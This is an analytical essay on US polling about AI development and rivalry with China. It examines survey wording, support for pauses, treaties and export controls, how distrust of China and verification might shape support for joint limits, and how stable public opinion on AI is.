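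People may instead have taken "faster than China" to mean having the better technology, so the United States could slow down until China caught up. On that reading, Pew's figures lead to nearly the same result, since 54 percent thought China was ahead or level and 12 percent thought the United States was ahead. Under both interpretations, the combination CBS found is consistent, but most Americans with an opinion about the contest could get what they want only if China slowed down too.

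Few people work through inequalities when they answer an online poll. Some may never have compared their two answers. Others may have had different kinds of AI in mind, wanting caution with programs that act on their own and faster progress on AI that helps find new medicines. This second group could be large, since CBS found that people were hopeful about medical and scientific breakthroughs. They could get both wishes even if nothing changed in China.

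Even people who insist that China slow down don't necessarily want mutual restraint, because the United States could use policy to try to hold China back while its own companies carried on. Change Research's March 2025 survey found majority support both for slowing China's AI development and for keeping America's lead. A June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, conducted by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, and published by TIME, points the same way. Sixty-three percent thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 percent preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

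The AI Policy Institute's results call for some caution, partly because the institute advocates for a cause and partly because of how it worded its questions. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI, but the question defined that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who saw AI purely as a rivalry could also choose it. The question about preventing any country from building powerful AI also assumed that the United States had an advantage to use, which only 12 percent of Americans believed when Pew asked two years later.

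Cooperation can also be part of a rivalry. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 42 percent wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14 percent wanted it to work alone. Such an alliance might agree on common safety rules, or pool its chips and engineers to beat China.

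## Support for limits that China would also accept

An American who opposes slowing AI development at home because China might get ahead has less reason to object if China slows down too. Whether she would support a joint slowdown depends on what holds China to it. Four proposals form a ladder of conditions, each adding a safeguard:

1. The United States stops developing more powerful AI, whatever China does.
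2. The United States stops if China promises to stop as well.
3. Both countries stop, and each can verify that the other has.
4. Both countries stop, with verification, and a country caught cheating pays a penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips.

Adding a safeguard to a limit may not increase support for it, because safeguards have drawbacks. Inspectors in American data centres might steal trade secrets, and penalties could fall on the United States. Someone who would welcome an immediate halt by American companies might still oppose letting Chinese officials verify it. To learn how people weigh safeguards against these drawbacks, pollsters would have to describe the same limit with different conditions attached, as they did with the nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. Few if any published polls on advanced AI have done this. Most leave China out, or mention it only as the country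 that would continue if the United States stopped.

### The closest questions

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents read short descriptions of the two kinds of AI in the title. The institute had a stake in the answers because the polling came out alongside a public statement it had organised, and evidence of public agreement was useful to that campaign. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute.

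The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute also campaigns for caution, but many of the survey's questions included the other side's objections. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of those questions.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides have reviewed, before asking them to decide. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the decisions 1,202 adults made between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

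| Proposal | What China does | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Not stated | 64% for | Future of Life Institute |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | Not stated | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | AI Policy Institute |
| The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | Not stated | 21% ban, 66% guardrails | AI Policy Institute |
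| Safety standards shared with other countries | Carries on unrestricted, in the opponents' argument | 55% for, 26% against | AI Policy Institute |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | Not stated | 74% for | Program for Public Consultation |

In none of these proposals does China promise to stop building more powerful AI, let alone open its data centres to inspectors.

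### Pauses that leave China out

An "immediate pause" could mean that the US government orders American companies to stop, or that every laboratory in the world stops at once. The 64 percent who supported one presumably include both people who would want the US to stop alone and people who assumed that everyone would stop, so the share willing to stop alone is probably smaller. When Politico's pollsters mentioned that the US might fall behind, respondents split, and Goddard quotes the finding that Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

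Support for a pause also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's survey asked about a ban similar to the Future of Life Institute's pause. The ban would make building more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research had shown them to be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, which was about as well as the pause did. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, meaning required safety measures to stop AI from evading human control or helping to make bioweapons, 21 percent chose the ban, and it lost by three to one. So at least two-thirds of the people who preferred a ban to no regulation didn't prefer it to guardrails. Support fell in both parties, from 73 to 26 percent among Democrats and from 56 to 18 percent among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute interprets the ban's win over no regulation as mostly a rejection of unregulated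 AI.

In the same Future of Life Institute survey, 73 percent of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37 percent supported both that and an immediate pause. Some may have wanted the pause first and slow development afterwards, while others may have agreed with any proposal that sounded careful.

Americans were giving similar answers before either survey. In September 2023, YouGov asked 1,118 people about superintelligence for the AI Policy Institute, and 63 percent of voters said that regulation should aim to prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Five other questions presented the argument that it would be better for the United States to have such AI than for China to, and a majority rejected it each time. Three differently worded questions in three years therefore found 63 or 64 percent in favour of stopping. Only the 2026 survey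 also offered guardrails as an alternative to a ban, and most people chose them, so opinion may not be as settled as these similar results suggest.

A poll about a treaty with China would have the same problem if it offered only a choice between a joint halt and an unrestrained race. The treaty would probably poll well, but some of its supporters would rather have safety rules at home and no treaty, so a fair poll would need to include that option.

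### Agreements with other countries

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. A global ban would include China, but the statement didn't mention the possibility of cheating. A respondent could agree because she wants a world without such data centres, and still want her senator to vote against a treaty that she expected China to break. The researchers then averaged this answer with views on banning smarter-than-human AI in general and on a global ban on developing sentient machines, which makes the combined score an even worse measure of support for a deal.

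Questions in two British polls also left out whether China would accept the limits. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), from the campaign group ControlAI, reports that 78 percent backed a global watchdog for AI development in a YouGov poll the group commissioned in October 2023. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73 percent favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, with Britain's AI Safety Institute as regulator. A global watchdog could include every country or only Britain's allies, and a British regulator has no power over laboratories in China.

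The AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards presented China as a country that would stay outside them. Respondents read that coordinating with allies would make standards more effective and stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read opponents' arguments, including a warning that American progress would slow while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The question therefore measured support for limits that China would *not* accept. A majority of respondents still supported them. Nineteen percent were unsure, and 68 percent of those who gave an opinion were in favor.

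The majority who supported the standards may not have expected to give up much. The question compared the standards to existing international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and aviation rules have not stopped manufacturers from building better aeroplanes. Halting the development of more powerful AI would require a larger sacrifice.

Voters in the same survey were somewhat more supportive of restricting China directly than of shared standards. Sixty-four percent supported controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them. The difference came mostly from Republicans, of whom 72 percent supported the controls and 49 percent supported the shared standards. Among Democrats, 61 percent supported the controls and 55 percent supported the standards. The sample included about 340 Republicans and a similar number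 of Democrats, so the gap between the parties on shared standards could be due to chance, but the 23-point gap between the two policies among Republicans almost certainly isn't.

The Maryland survey comes closest to the top of the ladder, because its treaty included an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was nearly equal among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent), though the American government had so far opposed such a ban. Respondents had also considered the main argument against it, which was that enemies using autonomous weapons might gain the upper hand if the United States restrained itself and its allies. Another counterargument was that these weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Between 60 and 64 percent found the counterarguments convincing, compared with 74 to 81 percent for the arguments in favour, which included the risk of the weapons getting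 out of control.

Sixty percent of respondents found even the least persuasive counterargument convincing. At least 34 percent of the sample must therefore have found it convincing and still favoured the treaty, which is nearly half of the treaty's supporters. These people had read an argument about the danger of a rival gaining an advantage, or about civilian lives, accepted that it had some force, and decided that the case for a ban was stronger. That makes the result more robust than a majority from a one-line question, at least among people who have had the same briefing, which most voters will never get.

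There are still good reasons not to treat the 74 percent as support for a treaty on advanced AI. Autonomous weapons are frightening, and banning them would take away nothing that most people use. A halt to more powerful AI might delay the medical discoveries that many Americans told CBS News they hoped for. The Maryland proposal also committed the United States only to working towards a treaty, and the published summary doesn't specify which countries would have to join. Support had been 81 percent in March 2024. If the earlier sample was about as large, the seven-point fall is more than chance would usually produce. Support for domestic testing of AI programs before their use fell by only two points.

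Military AI may be an easier subject for international rules than AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in seven countries in December 2025 with a conjoint survey experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary independently at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being picked. The proposals put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and were national or international. Across all seven countries, people slightly preferred international rules, and the preference was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace.

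The 2,012 Americans in the experiment strongly preferred safety to innovation but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Americans were slightly less favourable to international governance than those surveyed by Sargent and colleagues, who favoured multinational and public-private bodies to run advanced AI, but neither study suggests that Americans object to international arrangements as such. Neither study specified whether China would take part, so Americans who chose the "international" proposal may have been thinking of countries such as Canada and Japan.

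### Whether China would comply

An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Four percent trusted the party a great deal.

The group's summary is undated, but it cites a White House document from 2022 and was online by July 2024, so the interviews took place before the events of 2025 and 2026. Naming the Communist Party instead of China probably lowered trust, since few Americans view communists favorably. The group also sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", which indicates its political sympathies. Still, distrust would fall from 74 percent to below half only if the wording accounted for about a third of it, and the result among Democrats makes that hard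 to believe.

The same poll gives some idea of how much worry about China can reduce support for limits. The share of respondents who preferred limits on rapid AI development in the United States fell from 66 percent the first time they were asked to 50 percent the second time, a loss of about a quarter. Support for speed rose 14 percentage points from 19 percent, an increase the group reported as "14%". But the limits in question applied only to American development, and respondents weren't asked whether they would support them again if China accepted limits too.

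A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), measured trust in major powers among 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, in January 2026. But general trust in a government is a poor measure of whether people expect it to keep a particular agreement. Someone who thinks China's leaders fear losing control of AI might expect them to honour a limit out of self-interest, without trusting them on anything else.

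### What verification would change

An invented example shows how distrust could affect support for a deal. Let $t$ be the share of the public that trusts China to comply, $a$ the share of those people who back the deal, and $b$ the share of everyone else who does. Total support is then

$$S = ta + (1 - t)b$$

Suppose a quarter of the public trusts China to comply, 80 percent of those people support the deal, and 40 percent of everyone else does. Overall support is then $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.40$, or 50 percent. The 80 and 40 percent figures are made up, but the quarter is close to what America's New Majority Project found. It is slightly high, because the 26 percent who didn't express distrust may include people who weren't sure.

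If the deal includes inspections, people who distrust China can support it without changing their minds about its leaders, as long as they believe inspectors would catch any cheating in time. If the inspections convince half of them, and those people then back the deal at the same 80 percent rate as people who trust China, $b$ rises from 40 to 60 percent and total support rises from 50 to 65 percent. In this example, the distrustful outnumber the rest three to one, so persuading one percent of them adds three times as much support as persuading one percent of the others.

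Inspections could also backfire. If they convinced only a tenth of the distrustful, $b$ would be 44 percent and total support 53 percent. If the idea of foreign inspectors in American laboratories then put off another 10 percent of the public, support would fall to 43 percent, and the verified deal would be less popular than an unverified promise. The AI Policy Institute's respondents had already read a version of this objection, that agreements could "give foreign governments influence over U.S. companies".

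The example assumes that people reassured by verification would support limits as often as people who already trusted China, which is probably too optimistic. People who trust China may also like treaties in general or be more afraid of AI. Someone who dislikes all international agreements won't support limits just because he learns how inspectors count chips. If a poll found 80 percent support among people who trust China and 40 percent among the rest, the gap would therefore tend to overstate how much verification could raise support.

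The number of people inspections would convince depends on technical details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, much as Barnett's scheme would, and track AI chips to check compliance. Few voters will have an opinion on whether officials could find a hidden store of chips in Sichuan, so their answers would depend heavily on how confidently the pollster described the method.

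Inspectors can report that China has broken the agreement, but by then China may have the lead. Penalties give China a reason not to break it, provided that they hurt and other countries would impose them. Half of the Americans in the 2024 TIME poll wanted the United States to stop any country from building powerful AI. They seem comfortable with enforcement by their own government, but they may like it less if an international agency can also punish the United States.

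The Maryland result gives a rough idea of how far enforcement might overcome distrust. Suppose that 74 percent of its respondents also distrusted China. Even if all of the other 26 percent favoured the weapons treaty, at least 48 percent of the whole sample must have favoured it while distrusting China. That is about 65 percent of those who distrusted China. The same calculation for the AI Policy Institute's shared standards, which had no enforcement agency and left China free to carry on, gives at least 39 percent. Both figures combine polls taken at different times, and the treaty concerned weapons, so they are no substitute for asking people directly. But they make it unlikely that distrust of Beijing alone would prevent an enforced agreement.

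A pollster could measure the effect of each safeguard by randomly dividing 2,000 people into four groups of 500 and showing each group one proposal from the ladder, with safety rules at home as the alternative. Differences between groups would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to detect the 15-point gain in the invented example. Asking everyone beforehand whether they expected China to comply would replace the invented 80 and 40 percent with real figures, although the question might make some respondents more suspicious.

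## Whether people who fear AI are more or less hawkish toward China

Whether distrust of China would stop Americans from backing joint limits on AI depends partly on whether the people who most fear AI are also hawkish, meaning they prefer confronting a rival state through pressure, controls or military strength to accommodating it. If they are relaxed about China, joint limits have natural supporters. If they are also the most afraid of China, they want a deal more than anyone but expect China to break it.

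People who fear AI could plausibly be either less or more hawkish toward China than everyone else. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system could kill everyone has little reason to care which country builds it, and may start to see Beijing as a partner. But the more powerful someone thinks AI is, the more they may worry about China having it.

Fear of AI and hawkishness toward China might also be unrelated. Some people worry about most things, so they would score high on both even if neither attitude caused the other.

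### What the totals leave open

In the RAND survey by Sargent and colleagues, at least half of American adults must have given 6 or more out of 10 both to monitoring the most capable AI systems (78 percent did) and to American leadership in AI (72 percent). The overlap can't be larger than the smaller total, 72 percent. Everything in that range fits the published totals, including these three cases:

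| Share of adults who value both | Of those who value monitoring, share who value US leadership | Of everyone else, share who value US leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (smallest possible) | 64% | 100% |
| 56% (no relation) | 72% | 72% |
| 72% (largest possible) | 92% | 0% |

People who value monitoring care less about American leadership than other people do in the top row, and far more in the bottom row. A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each pair of answers, would show which row is closest to the truth. A regression can also show this using the full ratings, and can compare people of the same age or party.

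The totals imply that at least 64 percent of the people who value monitoring also value American leadership, so caring about AI safety can't have made most of them indifferent to who is ahead. But the totals don't guarantee any overlap among people with the strongest opinions. Forty-eight percent gave monitoring a 10 and 37 percent gave American leadership a 10, and those could be entirely different people.

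### The RAND regression

Sargent and colleagues did run a regression, but to explain a different answer: whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most popular choice was "none of the above". Their model, a multinomial logit, estimates how each attitude changes the odds of picking some other option instead:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{option } j)}{P(\text{none of the above})} = a_j + b_j m + c_j l + d_j h + \dots$$

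Here $m$ is the person's rating for monitoring, $l$ for American leadership and $h$ for concern about Chinese leadership, and the dots stand for sex, generation and income. One more point on a rating multiplies the odds by $e$ to the power of its coefficient. For monitoring and the multinational partnership the coefficient is 0.208, and $e^{0.208}$ is 1.23, so each point goes with 23 percent higher odds. Converted in this way, the estimates are:

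| Choice, against "none of the above" | Per point on monitoring | Per point on US leadership | Per point on concern about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | −4% (n.s.) |
| Public-private partnership | +2% (n.s.) | +28% | +4% (n.s.) |
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |
| Foreign government | −31% | +27% | +12% (n.s.) |
| No oversight necessary | −27% | +31% | 0% (n.s.) |

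(n.s. = not statistically significant, meaning too small to tell apart from chance.)

Each additional point of concern about China lowers the odds of preferring a multinational partnership to the US government by about 17 percent. The partnership's coefficient for concern about China is only −0.046, but that compares the partnership with "none of the above". Subtracting the government's coefficient, 0.135, gives −0.181 for the partnership compared with the government. The same calculation for monitoring gives 0.097, so each additional point raises those odds by about 10 percent.

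If someone's ratings both rise from 5 to 10, their odds of choosing the partnership over the government fall by about a third. The paper doesn't give standard errors, so it's hard to say how precise that figure is, but on these estimates fear of China outweighs the wish for monitoring.

Sargent and colleagues also conclude that valuing monitoring is associated with support for multinational governance "even among respondents who view AI through a lens of national competition". Their model doesn't test this, because it uses the same monitoring coefficient for everyone, whatever they think of China. Testing whether hawks differ would require an extra term that lets the coefficient vary with views of China.

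A bigger problem is that the survey had no question about catastrophe, and wanting AI monitored isn't the same as fearing one. The question was about safety monitoring of systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability" by, for example, the US government or a non-profit. Someone who wants inspectors in the laboratories to catch Chinese spies could answer 10, while someone who thinks such systems should never exist could answer 3 because he thinks monitoring them is hopeless.

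The model also leaves out party affiliation. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and people leaning Republican called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. RAND did its interviews a few months into Trump's second term, when Republicans had more reason to trust the federal government. Republicans may therefore have been more likely both to worry about China and to choose the US government, which could explain some of the link between the two answers.

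The paper reports only the correlation between the two questions about leadership, though the correlation of either with monitoring would have been more useful here. In RAND's companion report, people more familiar with AI put more weight on American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from broader views of China and not from fears about AI. If that's right, fear of AI and fear of China may be largely separate. But familiarity is a poor proxy for fear, since many people who know little about AI are scared of it.

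### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots*, the nine-country survey, comes closest to measuring how fear of AI relates to hawkishness. Its index of perceived AI risk averages agreement with four statements: that AI will cause mass unemployment, that people may lose control over their lives to it, that it will help parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. Respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

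People who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. Each extra point of perceived risk, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkishness and 0.45 for perceived benefits. The coefficient for perceived risk was higher, at 0.15, for the system that kills without human intervention.

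One interpretation in *Beyond Killer Robots* is a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous want their own military to have it because they expect other states to get it. Fear of AI would then make people more afraid of the rival. Another interpretation is that people who rate the risks highly simply expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad.

The security dilemma doesn't fit the American results very well. It implies that Americans who distrust China should be more supportive of military AI, but the coefficient for trust in China was close to zero (−0.001). In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia did support military AI more. However, the model controls for general hawkishness, which may absorb some of the effect of distrusting China.

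Response habits could also produce a coefficient as small as 0.10. Some people tend to choose high answers on any scale, which would make them look both more worried and more supportive. Confidence in the international order was also associated with support, again with a coefficient of 0.10 and against the researchers' expectations, which is roughly the result such a habit would produce.

None of this says whether people who fear AI are more hawkish, because the model compares people who are *equally* hawkish. But one of its technical checks sets a limit. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures how well the other predictors in a model account for a given one:

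$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation they account for. For perceived AI risk the VIF is 1.18, so $R^2$ is about 0.15. Hawkishness is only one of the other predictors, so its own correlation with perceived risk can't be much more than $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 0.39, in either direction. It's probably a good deal weaker, because moral opposition to autonomous weapons and perceived benefits are in the model too and should account for some of that 15 percent. Across these nine countries, then, fear of AI and hawkishness are loosely connected at most. The hawkishness in question was about military force in general, though, and not about China.

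The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg also suggests a weak connection. People who saw AI as more of a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, but the two groups differed less in whether they chose national or international rules. That choice depended more on whether respondents thought their country should work with others on global problems even if it meant giving up some sovereignty. If fear of AI made people care less about rivals, it should have increased support for international rules more than it did.

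In the American results, however, valuing monitoring did predict choosing a multinational partnership. It also raised the odds of choosing the US government, so perhaps people who want oversight trust public institutions in general.

### Export controls

Restricting AI chip sales to China is the obvious hawkish policy to compare with fear of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60 to 66 percent of 1,023 likely voters supported each of three bills to tighten these restrictions, and 13 to 15 percent opposed each one. But the full questionnaire, in the institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), has no question about fear of AI. Its *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) break the answers down by characteristics such as gender, party and age, so they can't be used to compare worried voters with unworried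 ones.

Two of the institute's older results can be roughly combined. TIME reports that 83 percent of Americans in one of the institute's polls thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and in the June 2024 poll 63 percent of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful models to adversaries such as China. If both figures hold for the same population, between 55 and 76 percent of the people who thought a catastrophe possible also wanted the ban, so most people with at least a mild fear of AI were hawkish on exports. The figures don't establish whether they were more hawkish than the other 17 percent, because support for the ban in that group could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

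Support for export controls is an awkward measure of hawkishness. A voter may want them to help America win, or because she thinks nobody should be building more powerful AI and cutting off one builder is a start. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to add checks and report signs that chips were going to banned countries or users. These requirements are similar to the chip tracking that some treaty proposals rely on for verification.

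At least some advocates of AI safety are also hawkish about chips. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, welcomed the 2026 results as support for "smart export controls". But we can't tell from one organisation how common this position is among such advocates, let alone among ordinary people who fear AI.

### Differences between groups

Comparing groups of voters seems to support the idea that fear of AI makes people see China as less of a rival. Balara (2025) reports on a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of countries like China. Women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 leaned more towards caution, while men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 leaned more towards speed. Pew found a similar split between men and women on American leadership in AI, which 50 percent of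 men and 36 percent of women called extremely or very important.

These partisan contrasts are weaker evidence about individuals than they appear. YouGov found in 2026 that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Pew found that 34 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans valued American leadership highly. If we treat liberals as Democrats and conservatives as Republicans, and assume that the parties are the same size and the two attitudes are unrelated within each party, then 42 percent of concerned people and 46 percent of unconcerned people would value American leadership highly. The 20-point gap between the parties would produce a gap of only 3 or 4 points between people who fear AI and people who don't, and a modest positive link within each party would be enough to reverse it.

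The parties don't always differ, either. In the older poll by America's New Majority Project, 43 percent of the group's "New Majority" and 42 percent of its "Left Minority" agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid AI development in the United States. Respondents at least had to compare the two fears, but someone very afraid of both could have answered either way.

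### The table nobody has published

Few if any published polls report how fear of an AI catastrophe relates to views of China, military spending or export controls. Pew Research Center (2026) may already have some of the data for a rough comparison. Its June 2026 survey found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important. The overlap between these groups could be anywhere from zero to 43 percent of adults. If the same respondents answered both questions, Pew could calculate the overlap from its records, though concern about AI in daily life is not a close measure of fear of extinction.

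A sample of 1,000 would be enough for a proper test, since a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Wording the questions would take more care. The AI question should specify a danger that exists whichever country builds the system, and the China question should leave AI out, for instance by asking whether the United States should defend Taiwan. Otherwise, fear of Chinese AI would raise both scores and make them correlate. Pollsters would also need to compare people within the same party. Even then, a positive correlation could mean that fear of AI makes people hawkish, or that people who already fear China find any powerful new technology more alarming.

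## How firm these opinions are

Pollsters can get an answer from almost anyone, including people who have never thought about the subject. An answer made up on the spot by someone with no prior opinion is called a non-attitude. If many answers about AI and China are non-attitudes, we can learn little from the poll majorities about what Americans would accept.

### Two accounts of weak opinions

The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

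People might have changed their minds, and Converse used the third interview to check. If opinions drift, answers given four years apart should match less well than those given two years apart. With a correlation of 0.4 across each two-year gap, for example, steady drift would leave about $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ across four years. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, Converse found roughly the same correlation over four years as over two. He concluded that a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that much of the randomness came from vague questions, not from people without opinions.

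John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues instead that most people hold many conflicting considerations and answer survey questions from whichever are on their minds at the time. A woman who has just read about the Hugging Face break-in may tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down. If she had just watched a report on Chinese drones, she might have said that slowing down was too risky for America. She would be sincere either way, but she doesn't have a settled opinion.

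Some simple algebra shows why steady poll results can't settle the matter. Let $q$ be a person's chance of giving the cautious answer on any one occasion, and $\bar q$ the average across the public. If each answer is a separate draw, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q(1 - \bar q)}$$

If everyone has a $q$ of 0.7, repeated polls will show about 70 percent in favour of caution, even though $r$ is zero and nobody has a fixed view. The polls will look the same if 70 percent of people are always cautious and the rest never are, but $r$ will then be 1. Only repeat interviews with the same people can distinguish the two cases.

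Low salience is a different weakness. A man can spend thirty years wanting to abolish daylight saving time and never cast a vote because of it. His opinion is firm, but politicians can safely ignore it. Conversely, a voter may care a lot about AI and have no idea what she wants the government to do.

### "Not sure"

A third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure which country leads in AI, but people can be unsure who is ahead and still know what policy they want. In RAND's survey, "none of the above" was the most common answer on who should run advanced AI. Some of those respondents may have had no opinion, and others may have firmly distrusted every institution on the list.

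Better evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center on two surveys of a probability panel. The centre asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of American life over the next ten years. Thirty percent of respondents were unsure about "U.S. competition with China", more than for any other area. Only 8 percent were unsure about personal privacy and 10 percent about medical research. Even among heavy users of AI, 27 percent were unsure about China, compared with 40 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. The question's wording may partly explain this uncertainty, because a "negative impact" on competition could mean that America falls behind or that the competition becomes more dangerous.

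Some of this uncertainty seems to be about China rather than AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 13 percent of registered voters had no opinion on how Trump was handling policy toward China, compared with 4 percent for his foreign policy as a whole. AI adds uncertainty too, as 16 percent couldn't say which party would handle it better, compared with 4 to 6 percent for each of six other issues.

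People also seem surer about whether AI needs more regulation than about who should take the lead. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1 percent were unsure. In the spring, 33 percent had been unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. The contrast may be exaggerated, since a figure as low as 1 percent suggests that the summer question didn't show respondents a "not sure" option.

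### Different words, different answers

In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent expected it to do more good than harm. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked 2,444 adults a similar question without that description and with more answer options, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. The group wasn't sure why the results differed so much, but suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people picture something frightening. A 39-point gap within a few months suggests that opinion wasn't settled.

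By June 2026 Americans had heard much more about AI. In its survey that month, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The questions described somewhat different policies, so wording alone probably accounts for less than the 19-point range. In every version, at least five respondents chose oversight for every two who chose the alternative.

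The same survey found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails. Voters with stable preferences could produce this drop. Someone who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would choose the ban in the first question and guardrails in the second. The same is true of the ban on more powerful AI, which lost most of its support in the same way. To measure a wording effect, pollsters have to offer the same choice in different words.

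International questions come closer to that. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Balara reports that 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent independence. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards and got a much more lopsided result. The table compares both with three of the institute's domestic questions, and the last column leaves out people who were unsure.

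| Proposal | For | Against, or for the alternative | For, among those with an opinion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 91% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required safety review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 75% | AI Policy Institute |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% | 68% | AI Policy Institute |
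| Coordinate rules with other countries, or act independently | 51% | 49% | 51% | Balara |

Results on the two international questions differ by 17 points, about the same as the spread among the domestic questions. But domestic oversight has enough support to keep a large majority even in its lowest result, while international coordination goes from a two-to-one lead on one question to a tie on the other.

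Some of that gap may come from which countries respondents had in mind as partners. The institute's question mentioned allies, while Fox's "other countries" could include China. Fox's either-or question also brought out party differences. Six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently and six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, whereas support for the institute's shared standards differed by only 6 points between the parties.

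### Asking the same people again

In the Annenberg surveys, 1,241 people answered twice, about four months apart. Their two sets of answers on AI's overall effect on the United States correlated at 0.64, and their views on new data centres in their area at 0.55. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, a useful benchmark because they describe behaviour, correlated at 0.66. People's expectations of AI were therefore almost as stable as their reports of using it.

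The 0.64 slightly overstates how firm the public's opinions are, because it covers only the 1,089 people who gave a usable answer in every interview. About one in eight did not, presumably because most of them weren't sure, and these are the people most likely to have no opinion.

The lower correlation on data centres probably reflects some real change in opinion. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two surveys, and by about 12 points among the people who took both. If people had answered at random, roughly as many would have moved towards supporting data centres as towards opposing them.

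Two interviews are too few to separate drifting opinions from random answers, which Converse could do with three. A more important limitation for AI and foreign policy is that the centre asked about competition with China only once. Few if any pollsters have published repeat interviews on such questions.

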